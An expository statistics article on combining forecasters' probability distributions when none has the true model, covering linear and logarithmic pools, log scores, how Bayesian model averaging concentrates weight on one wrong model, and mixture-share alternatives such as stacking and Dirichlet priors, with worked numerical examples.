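# Weighting forecasters in pooled probability predictions when none of them has the true model

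## Pooled forecasts, scores and the missing true model

A pooled forecast is a single probability distribution that combines several others. A central bank may have three models that disagree about next quarter's inflation, or a panel of climate scientists may put the chance of a given warming at 30%, 50% and 70%, but someone still has to act on one figure. The usual method is to take a weighted average, where the weights determine how much each source counts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the practice to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. When Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*, there was already enough literature for an extensive annotated bibliography.

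The word *forecaster* covers any source that gives a probability distribution before the outcome is known, whether a person, a statistical model or an AI system. In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano likewise accept undocumented personal judgment as a "model" if it meets this condition.

### Two ways to average

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the forecasters' distributions. Forecaster $i$ gives outcome $y$ the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the density) $p_i(y)$. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, and the pool is

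$$p_{\text{lin}}(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y).$$

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric average instead. Geometric averages of probabilities do not in general sum to one, so the formula divides by their total:

$$p_{\text{log}}(y)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}{\sum_{y'}\prod_i p_i(y')^{w_i}},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $y$ is continuous.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the linear and logarithmic pools to two reports, 30% and 80%, for the same yes-or-no event. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric averages are √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.490 for "yes" and √(0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.374 for "no". Dividing 0.490 by their sum, 0.864, gives a pooled probability of about 0.57.

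The difference of two percentage points is small, but it grows quickly as one forecast approaches 0% or 100%. Reports of 1% and 50% give a linear pool of 25.5% and a logarithmic pool of about 9%. If a forecaster with any weight reports exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others report.

Dietrich and List present a theorem that supports the linear pool. When there are more than two possible states of the world, the linear pool is the only rule that meets two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event, and the pool matches the forecasters' opinion when they all agree. But each forecaster's weight must then be the same for every event. A panel cannot give the oceanographer more weight on sea level and the chemist more on emissions, because the pooled numbers might no longer add up as probabilities should.

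The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. Suppose both forecasters in the example learn a new fact and agree that it is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. They can each double their odds before pooling, or pool first and then double the pooled odds. The logarithmic pool gives 72% either way, because doubling every forecaster's odds also doubles their geometric average when the weights sum to one. The linear pool gives 68% if they update first and 71% if they pool first, unless the weights change too.

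That property is one reason why *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses a logarithmic pool to test a statistical model of Italian football against the betting market. A weight near zero on the model would mean that the market already reflects the model's information. Across 2,660 test matches, the pool and the market alone both had an average log loss of 0.9620.

Neither linear nor geometric averaging is correct in general. Tammet and colleagues derive the conditions under which each gives the right probability. Linear averaging is right when exactly one of several cases holds and the weights are the probabilities of those cases. Equal-weight geometric averaging is right when, for instance, both forecasters are repeating the same evidence. If they have separate evidence, both methods give probabilities that are not extreme enough. For example, two independent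 pieces of evidence that would each raise a 50% chance to 80% together justify 94%, but both methods pool the two 80% forecasts to 80%.

The linear pool also tends to spread out, which matters for forecasts of dates and quantities. Its variance is the weighted average of the forecasters' variances plus a term for how far apart their means lie. If the forecasters are calibrated (things they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and so on), the pool is too wide. This result is from Gneiting and Ranjan, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies it to survival curves. Good weights alone do not fix the problem. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) treats the pool's reliability as a separate question from the weights, which set each model's contribution.

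### Scoring a forecast against the truth

To learn weights from outcomes one needs a measure of how well each forecaster did. The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or density, that the forecast gave to what happened:

$$S(p,y)=\log p(y).$$

A higher log score is better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores −0.11 if it happens and −2.30 if it does not. Geweke and Amisano point out that raising $e$ to a forecaster's average score over many events gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecaster assigned to what happened.

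Two properties recommend it. The score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters who want the highest expected score do best to report what they believe. It is also *local*, since only the probability of the actual outcome matters and not how the forecaster divided the rest among things that never happened. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, cite proofs that, up to a change of scale and origin, no other score has both properties. (For discrete outcomes the proof needs at least three of them.)

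The log score also measures distance from the truth, in a precise sense. Let $q$ be the distribution that really generates the outcomes. The expected log score of a forecast $p$ is then

$$\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)-\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is the expected log score lost by using $p$ instead of the true distribution $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ coincide. The sum before it does not depend on the forecaster, so if one forecaster's expected log score is higher than another's, their KL divergence is lower by the same amount. Over a long run of outcomes, the average score converges to its expectation, provided the process is stable enough for a law of large numbers to hold.

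Suppose it rains on 70% of days in some town, independently.

| Forecast of rain | Expected log score | KL divergence from the truth | Expected loss under the quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (the truth) | −0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.082 | 0.08 |
| 90% | −0.765 | 0.154 | 0.08 |

Both wrong forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, but the confident one loses nearly twice as much and scores worse than a forecast of 50%.

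The quadratic score in the last column is another proper score, one of several that *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) lists alongside the log score. It penalizes squared distance and gives the same two forecasts equal scores. Every proper score ranks the true distribution first in expectation, so the choice of score hardly matters if that distribution is among the candidates. If all the candidates are wrong, which one is best depends on the score, and under the log score it is the one with the lowest KL divergence.

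Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels the unknown term in $q$, so forecasters can be ranked without knowing $q$. But because that term is unknown, the scores are not enough to determine how far the leader is from the truth. An excellent forecaster in a noisy world and a poor one in a predictable world can have identical average scores.

### Where the true model stands

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted the possible situations by how the true model, the $q$ above, relates to the candidates. Yao describes their scheme as follows.

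In an *M-closed* problem, one of the candidates is the true model, but nobody knows which. Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone secretly picks one and tosses it every day. If one forecaster always gives heads a 30% chance and another always gives it 80%, the problem is M-closed because one of them has the true model.

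In an *M-complete* problem, the true model exists but is not among the candidates. The analyst has fully specified beliefs about it, but works with the simpler candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. A weather service is roughly in this position if it trusts a large simulation but wants to choose a rule of thumb to print in a leaflet.

In an *M-open* problem, the true model is not among the candidates, and nobody can write it down because they lack the time, knowledge or computing power.

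The border between M-complete and M-open is blurred. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) bases it on whether anyone has formulated an acceptable belief model, while *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) uses an "M-completed" view that drops the idea of a true model and keeps only a reference model to judge against. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the definitions are not settled, and that any argument about what happens with endless data needs a data-generating process and so assumes M-complete, even when its intended use is M-open. This applies to the KL calculation above, which supposes that $q$ exists. For questions about weights, the border matters less than whether the true model is among the candidates. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, makes only that distinction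 and uses M-open for every case in which the true model is not a candidate.

Survey forecasts are almost always M-open, meaning that no respondent has the true model. A researcher asked when machines will outdo people at every job would have the true model only if her probability curve matched, at every year, the process that will produce the date. She has only partial information, and she answers in round numbers. The event will also happen only once, so there is no long run of similar events from which to estimate a true frequency. Adding respondents helps little, because even a thousand curves are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The exceptions are questions with a known mechanism, such as the odds in a raffle with an announced number of tickets.

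The literature makes this argument about formal models, not people. Steel considers M-open the more realistic setting for economic modelling, and Yao sees little reason to believe that any model reflects the truth, outside rare cases such as computer simulations. A respondent's hunch seems no more likely to reflect the truth than an econometrician's equations.

### What a weight stands for

Neither pooling formula defines what its weights represent. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, stress that linear and logarithmic pools are ways to aggregate forecasts and are not in themselves Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule can update a weight only if the weight represents something unknown that outcomes provide evidence about. There are two candidates for this unknown, and they are easy to confuse because both produce a linear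 pool.

A forecaster's weight can be interpreted as the probability that the forecaster is right. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses this interpretation, and *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) defines the BMA weight as the probability that a model coincides with the data-generating process. A weight can also be interpreted as a mixing proportion, which doesn't require any forecaster to be right. The analyst assumes that some blend of the forecasters describes the outcomes and estimates that blend.

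In the drawer example, two coins that land heads 30% and 80% of the time each have a weight of one half. If someone picks one coin at the start and keeps it, the weight is the probability that this is the coin in use. If someone picks afresh every morning, the weight is the share of days on which each coin is used. The chance of heads tomorrow is 55% in both cases, but the chance of heads on both of the next two days is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 36.5% when the coin stays the same and 0.55² ≈ 30% when it is picked daily. If the coin stays the same, heads on Monday is evidence about which coin it is, and therefore about Tuesday's result. With daily picks in known shares, Monday's result is no evidence about Tuesday's, and if the shares are unknown, it is evidence only about the shares.

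Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, distinguishes two questions about the same data. The first assumes that "exactly one of the hypotheses" generated all the data so far, and the second assumes that some linear combination of them did. Both are proper Bayesian questions, but in his view people go wrong when they use Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which addresses the first, as a method for combining models. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) draws a similar distinction between combining forecasts to get the best forecast and averaging models to find out how probable each one is.

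In an M-open setting, every forecaster is known to be wrong, so if a forecaster's weight is read as the probability of being right, every weight should be zero. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) holds that it makes no sense to assign prior probabilities to models in this setting. Steel accepts such priors, treating them as beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the real process. This is a reasonable account of where the starting weights come from, but Bayes' rule still updates them as if one of the models were true.

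The two readings also differ on whether the weights end up on one forecaster. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) states that when all the forecasters are wrong, BMA will in the long run almost always put nearly all the weight on the one with the lowest KL divergence. The best mixture, according to Geweke and Amisano, usually gives weight to several.

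A small example illustrates both. An event has a 50% chance of happening each day, independently of other days. Forecaster A gives it a probability of 30% every day and forecaster B gives it 80%, so neither has the true model.

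## Weights as the probability that one forecaster is right

In Bayesian model averaging, A's weight is the probability that A has the true model, and Bayes' rule determines how it changes. Each new weight is the old weight times the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights sum to one:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{w_{i,t-1}\,p_{i,t}(y_t)}{\sum_j w_{j,t-1}\,p_{j,t}(y_t)}.$$

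Here $p_{i,t}$ is forecaster $i$'s distribution for day $t$ and $y_t$ is the outcome. If forecaster $i$ is right, the outcome had probability $p_{i,t}(y_t)$, so the forecast can serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The denominator is the linear pool's probability for the outcome.

### Three days by hand

Suppose A and B start with half the weight each, and the event happens on the first day but not on the second or third.

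| Day | Pool's forecast | Event? | A: weight × probability | B: weight × probability | New weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | yes | 0.500 × 0.3 = 0.150 | 0.500 × 0.8 = 0.400 | 27%, 73% |
| 2 | 66% | no | 0.273 × 0.7 = 0.191 | 0.727 × 0.2 = 0.145 | 57%, 43% |
| 3 | 52% | no | 0.568 × 0.7 = 0.397 | 0.432 × 0.2 = 0.086 | 82%, 18% |

The order of the days doesn't affect the final weights. Each day with an event multiplies the odds on A by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each day without one multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. After these three days, the odds are 0.375 × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 4.6 to 1 in A's favour, and the pool's forecast for day four is 39%.

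The rule also works for forecasters who, unlike A and B, change their forecasts. A statistical model usually re-estimates its parameters as data come in, so its forecast for day 100 differs from its forecast for day 1. The product of the probabilities it successively gave to each day's outcome is its *marginal likelihood*, which textbooks use to define BMA weights.

Early forecasts depend on the prior for the parameters, which can distort the weights. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Normal priors with scales of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all almost flat over that range, so the posterior distribution of the parameter is practically the same under each. But widening the scale from 10 to 100 or 1,000 divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider priors spread the early forecasts over values that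 never occur.

### How far the pool can fall behind

Over the three days in the table, the pool gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 0.55, 0.336 and 0.484, whose product is 0.0895. A's product is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 and B's is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. The average of these two products is also 0.0895.

This always happens, because each day's rescaling cancels against the pool's probability for that day. Over $T$ days,

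$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{pool},t}(y_t)=\sum_i w_{i,0}\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t}(y_t).$$

If $N$ forecasters start with equal weights, the right-hand side is an average of $N$ non-negative numbers, so it is at least one $N$th of the largest. Taking logarithms, and writing $S$ for the total log score over the period,

$$S_{\text{pool}}\;\ge\;\max_i S_i-\log N.$$

The pool's total log score is therefore at most $\log N$ below the best forecaster's. In the table, A's total is −1.92 and the pool's is −2.41, a gap of 0.50 *nats* (the unit of log score when logarithms are natural). The limit for two forecasters is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

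This argument doesn't require a true model or even random outcomes. It holds even if an opponent picked the outcomes after reading the forecasts. The result belongs to a branch of learning theory called prediction with expert advice, and is a special case of a method that the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1990. His *Aggregating strategies* describes the method as a generalization of the Bayesian rule whose total loss is not much bigger than that of the strategies in the pool "whatever states of Nature".

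Vovk's aggregating algorithm multiplies each forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. With the negative log score as the loss and $\eta=1$, the multiplier is the forecast probability itself, and the algorithm is the BMA update. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) calls the two virtually identical, with the main difference that the algorithm doesn't require experts to follow any prediction strategy. For other suitable losses, *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) shows that the pool's cumulative loss exceeds that of the best of $N$ forecasters by at most $(\log N)/\eta$. With unequal starting weights, *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) replaces $\log N$ by $\log(1/w_{i,0})$, so the bound is looser for a forecaster who started with little weight.

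The guarantee is stronger when there are more outcomes. For 1,000 forecasters, the limit is 6.9 nats in total. Over 1,000 outcomes, that is a negligible 0.007 nats each. Over three outcomes, it is 2.3 nats each, the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 90% and 9%. The guarantee is also only relative to the best single forecaster in the pool, who may be poor.

### Why the weight ends up on one forecaster

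The bound limits the pool's losses but leaves open where the weights go. To find out, take a fixed, finite set of forecasters, each of whom gives the same distribution every day, and let the outcomes be independent draws from the true distribution $q$. Dividing A's update by B's removes the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

$$\log\frac{w_{A,n}}{w_{B,n}}=\log\frac{w_{A,0}}{w_{B,0}}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_A(y_t)}{p_B(y_t)}.$$

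Each term in the sum is A's log score minus B's on one day. Its expected value is the difference between their KL divergences from the truth,

$$\Delta=\text{KL}(q,p_B)-\text{KL}(q,p_A).$$

By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms tends to $\Delta$. If A is closer to the truth than B, $\Delta$ is positive, the log ratio grows roughly like $n\Delta$, and the odds on A grow roughly like $e^{n\Delta}$, so B's weight goes to zero. The same argument applies to every other forecaster who is further from the truth than A, and since there are finitely many of them, their combined weight also goes to zero. The proof doesn't require $\text{KL}(q,p_A)$ to be zero, so if A is the closest forecaster, A's weight goes to one even if $p_A$ differs from $q$.

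In the example, an event changes the log ratio by log(0.3/0.8) = −0.98, and a day without one changes it by log(0.7/0.2) = +1.25. The two outcomes are equally likely, so A gains 0.136 nats a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12.

| Days | Mean of the log ratio | Standard deviation | Chance that B has more weight than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 270 | 37 | 18 | 2% |
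| 500 | 68 | 25 | 0.3% |

A log ratio of 6.8 means odds of about 900 to 1 on A. But luck still matters a lot after 50 days, because the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and B has over 99% of the weight in about 6% of possible histories. After 500 days, the mean is nearly three standard deviations from zero, and the typical odds on A are a 30-digit number to 1. The starting weights matter less over time. If A had started with 1% of the weight, it would need 4.6 nats to reach equal weight with B, which takes 34 days at the average rate.

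So nearly all the weight goes to A, who says 30% every day about an event that happens half the time. If we read that weight as the probability that A is right, we must conclude that the event's probability is almost certainly 30%, which is false.

Li and Dunson (2018), in *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities*, explain that Bayesian model probabilities only measure performance relative to the other candidates. A poor model gets a high probability if its competitors are worse, and a good one can get a low probability if it has many good or similar competitors. They propose an absolute weight, $e^{-n\,\text{KL}(q,p_i)}$, which shrinks as evidence against a model builds up. A's absolute weight after 50 days would be 1.3%, and dividing it by the sum of A's and B's absolute weights gives a relative weight of 99.9%. Computing an absolute weight requires the true distribution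 $q$, so Li and Dunson substitute a very flexible reference model for it.

The general theory is older. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that the posterior distribution ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which may contain more than one point, and that it need not converge within this set. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which it does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior concentrates near the points with the lowest KL divergence.

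Concentrating the weight on A also makes the forecasts worse in this example. With both weights kept at one half, the pooled forecast would have been 55% every day and lost 0.005 nats a day relative to the truth, compared with 0.087 for following A alone. Stacking builds on this observation by choosing weights according to how well the combined forecast predicts.

### When two forecasters are equally wrong

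Suppose B says 70% instead of 80%. The two forecasters are now equally far from the truth, so $\Delta$ is zero, but the weights still don't stay near one half. Every event moves the log ratio by log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and every day without one moves it by +0.85, so the log ratio is a random walk with no drift. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of days.

A weight of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, or a log ratio of 2.94 in either direction. The log ratio reaches that size when the number of days with the event and the number without it differ by only four. After 100 days, a fair process produces at least that difference about 76% of the time, so one of the forecasters usually has over 95% of the weight, and which one it is depends only on chance. After 10,000 days the probability is about 98%. The other forecaster can still take the lead later, because a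 random walk of this kind always returns to zero eventually.

If 48 events occur in 100 days, the forecaster who says 30% has 97% of the weight. But that forecaster expected 30 events, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the record is nearly four standard deviations from the forecast. It is even further from the 70 events the other forecaster expected. Anyone who compared the forecasts with the record would reject both, but the weights reflect only how well each forecaster did relative to the other.

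Ziheng Yang and Tianqi Zhu studied this behaviour because biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA often get implausibly high probabilities for the branching patterns they infer. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from just 739 positions in the genome. Because most of these probabilities are 100%, researchers now commonly print only the lower ones.

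In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018), the simplest case is a fair coin and two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. Each starts with half the weight. Only 11 possible counts of heads, from five below half to five above, leave both models with more than 1% of the weight. The more tosses there are, the less likely those counts become:

| Tosses | Chance that both models keep more than 1% |
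|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

The data contain no information for or against either model, but after a million tosses one of them almost always has over 99% of the weight.

Exact ties are rare in practice, so near ties matter more. When Yang and Zhu changed the first model to 42%, it became slightly less wrong than the 60% model, and with enough tosses it must receive nearly all the weight. Yet after 1,000 tosses the worse model has over 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such an error stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The errors arise when the models are wrong in opposite directions. If the models' probabilities are 40% and 42%, both too low, the better model gains the weight without this problem.

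Simulated DNA showed the same pattern. The data came from a known tree for four species, with mutation rates that varied along the sequence, but the analysis assumed a single rate. Every candidate model was therefore wrong, although the one with the true tree was the least wrong. A wrong tree got over 99% of the weight in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 positions and in 16.6% of those with 10,000. With enough data, the true tree would eventually get nearly all the weight.

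Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, generalize the result. They define the effect size as the mean of the log ratio divided by its standard deviation. In large samples, the better of two wrong models gets nearly all the weight with probability $\Phi(\text{effect size})$ and nearly none otherwise, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At an effect size of zero, either model is equally likely to get nearly all the weight. At an effect size of 2, the worse model still gets it about once in 50 times. For the forecasters who say 30% and 80%, the effect size reaches 2 after about 270 days, as in the second row of the earlier table.

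One remedy for extreme weights is to compute them many times on resampled data and average the results. Each resample draws outcomes from the record at random, with replacement, and about 100 resamples are typical. If one model leads only because of a few lucky days, some resamples will leave those days out and favour the other model, so the average is less extreme. At an effect size of 2, fewer than 7 analyses in 100,000 give the better model less than 10% of the weight. When two models are exactly tied, the average weight approaches one half if the resamples are suitably smaller than the dataset, but it can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if they are the same size. The method is slightly too cautious when one model is true, and the theory covers only independent outcomes.

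These extreme weights are not obviously a mistake. Yang and Zhu describe one position on which Bayes' rule worked correctly and the user erred by leaving out the true model. If the coin must land heads either 40% or 60% of the time, a dozen more heads than tails is strong evidence for 60%. That defence is sound for M-closed problems, but it is little help to someone pooling forecasts who knows that the premise is false and has no true model to add. Yang and Zhu themselves object that such extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference.

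The problem also depends on having a short list of discrete candidates. If the analyst allowed every probability between 30% and 70%, the posterior would settle near 50%, the correct value. The blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) notes that statisticians are usually happy with full Bayes for continuous parameters, even though discrete models can be embedded in a continuous space and continuous models can be divided into discrete ones. According to the post, no theory yet unifies the two cases. Forecasters nearly always form a short, discrete list, because nobody can survey a forecaster for every probability in the range.

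### What the proof assumes

The concentration proof relies on conditions that real forecasting problems often break. The $\log N$ bound needs none of them.

*Stationary outcomes.* A beats B only while the event's rate is below 56%. Suppose the rate rises from 50% to 70% after 500 days. B is now better by 0.31 nats a day, but A has an average lead of 68 nats, so B needs about 219 days to catch up. Until then, the pool gives more weight to the worse forecaster. The $\log N$ bound still holds because it compares total scores since day one, and A's total is still higher. Analysts who expect such changes use methods that gradually reduce the weight of old outcomes.

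The update assumes that outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the weather comes in ten-day spells, so that every outcome repeats ten times. After 500 days there are 50 spells, and B has the same 16% probability of being ahead as after 50 independent days. But the update counts each spell ten times, so the log ratio has a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 79, and the weights are far more extreme than the evidence justifies. The weights still eventually concentrate on A, since the average gain per day is unchanged.

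*A unique best forecaster.* An exact tie between different forecasters gives the random walk described above, while the weights of identical forecasters keep the same ratio. With a near tie, the weights concentrate on the better forecaster, but they can take a very long time to do so reliably. For forecasts of 31% and 70%, reaching an effect size of 2 takes about 32,000 days, or 88 years. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, warn that a new sample from the same source can drastically change which model gets all the weight.

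A forecaster's weight reflects its whole record, so if the forecaster is improving, the weight may be a poor guide to its next forecast. Suppose B says 80% for a year, then looks at the record and switches to 50%. B now has the true model and gains 0.087 nats a day on A, but it starts about 50 nats behind and needs another 569 days to catch up. If forecasters keep learning, the average difference between their scores may never converge, and then the proof doesn't determine a winner.

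It matters that the set of candidates is finite, because with infinitely many, each one's weight can go to zero while their combined weight does not. Large and growing families of models can cause problems even in ordinary regression. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data with noise of varying size and used models that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more parameters.

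The formula also assumes that no forecaster gives zero probability to something that can happen. A forecaster who does so loses all weight the first time it happens and can never regain any, however good their later forecasts are.

### Concentration among models written by a language model

Large Language Bayes, a method Justin Domke proposed in 2025, involves far more candidates and far fewer outcomes than the coin examples. A user describes a problem in words, a language model writes many candidate statistical models as short programs, and BMA combines their predictions. There is no reason to think that any of the programs matches the process behind the data, so the problem is M-open.

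Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, tested the weights on three tasks: predicting American counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, from inland floods and from wildfires. For each task, they had the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B write 250 programs, discarded duplicates and programs that failed to run, and fitted the rest to 20 counties. They compared the BMA weights with a version of stacking by scoring both on 10 other counties.

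| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out log score: BMA | Held-out log score: stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

After 20 counties, BMA had put nearly all the weight on one program in all three tasks. Weight can concentrate this quickly because leads add up across counties. A lead of 0.35 nats per county becomes 7 nats over 20 counties, or odds of about 1,100 to 1, and some large gaps are likely among many candidates.

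BMA and stacking did not always give the most weight to the same program. In the wildfire task, the program with 99.8% of the BMA weight got only a third of the stacking weight. In the hurricane task, the program with the most BMA weight was not among the three with the most stacking weight. These differences are hard to reconcile with near certainty that one program was right, but stacking's more spread-out weights predicted no better. The held-out scores were almost identical, with BMA slightly ahead on hurricanes and slightly behind on wildfires. Ten counties per task are too few to separate the methods, and Bhide and colleagues had also added a penalty that kept the stacking weights close to the BMA weights. They claim only that stacking represents the uncertainty about the models better without losing accuracy, and they acknowledge that the experiments do not establish that its weights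 capture the true uncertainty.

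## Weights as shares in a mixture

When weights are mixing proportions, the analyst treats each day's outcome as if someone had picked a forecaster that day, with probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_N$, and drawn the outcome from that forecaster's distribution. The outcomes are then evidence about the unknown shares, and the analyst can use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about them, as in the drawer example with daily picks.

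### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule needs a prior over every possible set of shares. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its density is

$$p(w)\propto\prod_i w_i^{\alpha_i-1},$$

where each forecaster has a positive parameter $\alpha_i$. Write $\alpha_0$ for the total of these parameters. Forecaster $i$'s average share is $\alpha_i/\alpha_0$, and a larger total keeps the shares closer to their averages. If every parameter is 1, the density is flat, so all sets of shares are equally likely. If the parameters are far below 1, most of the prior probability lies near the corners, where one forecaster has almost everything.

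Given the shares, the probability of each day's outcome is the linear pool's probability for it. Multiplying over $T$ days gives the posterior:

$$p(w\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\;\propto\;\prod_i w_i^{\alpha_i-1}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}(y_t)\Big).$$

The likelihood here is a product of weighted sums, while BMA uses a weighted sum of products. For the three days in the earlier table (an event, then two days without one), and with $w$ as A's share, the likelihood is

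$$\big(0.3w+0.8(1-w)\big)\big(0.7w+0.2(1-w)\big)^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each way of assigning the three days to A and B. BMA assumes that one forecaster generated every outcome, so it allows only two of the eight assignments, all three days to A or all three to B. Under BMA, one badly predicted day therefore counts against a forecaster's whole record, whereas in the mixture that day's outcome may have come from the other forecaster.

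| Day | Event? | BMA weight on A | Mean share of A (flat prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 27% | 42% |
| 2 | no | 57% | 52% |
| 3 | no | 82% | 60% |

The pool is linear in the shares, so the next forecast depends on the shares only through their posterior mean. For day four, the mixture gives 50% and BMA gives 39%.

If we knew which forecaster each outcome came from, the update would just be counting: the posterior would be another Dirichlet, with each forecaster's count of outcomes added to their parameter. Matano and Irie use this rule as one step of a sampling algorithm. We don't know the assignments, but the posterior mean has the same form with expected counts:

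$$E[w_i\mid\text{data}]=\frac{\alpha_i+E[n_i\mid\text{data}]}{\alpha_0+T}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of outcomes that came from forecaster $i$. After the three days, the expected count for A is 2.01, and (1 + 2.01)/(2 + 3) gives the 60% in the table.

BMA is a limiting case of this model. As all the Dirichlet parameters shrink towards zero in fixed proportions, the prior concentrates on the corners, where one forecaster has the entire share, and the posterior mean shares become the BMA weights. Even very small positive parameters leave some prior probability for mixtures of several forecasters, and with enough outcomes the posterior will move to those mixtures if they predict better.

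### What the posterior settles on

Let $p_w$ be the pool with shares $w$, and $M(w)=E_q\log p_w(Y)$ its expected log score under the true distribution $q$. As with single forecasters, a higher expected score means a lower KL divergence from $q$. Over $T$ independent outcomes, the log likelihood is roughly $T\,M(w)$, so shares that score $\delta$ nats per outcome below the best ones have a likelihood about $e^{-T\delta}$ times as large. The posterior therefore concentrates, as $T$ grows, on the mixture with the smallest KL divergence from $q$. BMA puts all its weight on one forecaster for the same reason, since it compares only the individual forecasters and not mixtures of them.

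In the running example, the pool's probability for the event is $0.8-0.5w$. This equals the true probability of 50% when $w$ is 0.6, so the posterior converges to weights of 60% for A and 40% for B. The posterior's standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 14 percentage points after 50 days and 4.5 after 500. After 500 days, BMA's forecast is typically close to 30%.

Matano and Irie prove a general version as their Proposition 1. It covers any family of combined forecasts that depends on unknown parameters, including families in which the weights vary with the outcome. The outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, and the forecasters' densities must stay fixed. The proposition then has five conditions:

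- Every parameter value gives a proper density, which is positive at the outcomes that occur and has a finite expected log score.
- The average log score converges to its expected value uniformly, meaning for all parameter values at once.
- The best possible expected log score is finite, and at least one parameter value reaches it.
- Parameter values more than a given distance from the best ones score worse by at least some fixed amount.
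- The prior gives positive probability to the set of values within any given margin of the best score.

Under these conditions, the posterior probability of lying more than any fixed distance from the best values goes to zero.

For a linear pool with a Dirichlet prior, it's enough that each forecaster's log score has a finite expected absolute value. The possible shares form a closed and bounded set, the prior covers all of it, and the pool's log score always lies between the forecasters' lowest and highest. Matano and Irie show that properties like these imply the last four conditions. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that can happen violates the first condition only at the point where that forecaster has all the weight. Under BMA, that forecaster's weight falls to zero permanently once the event happens.

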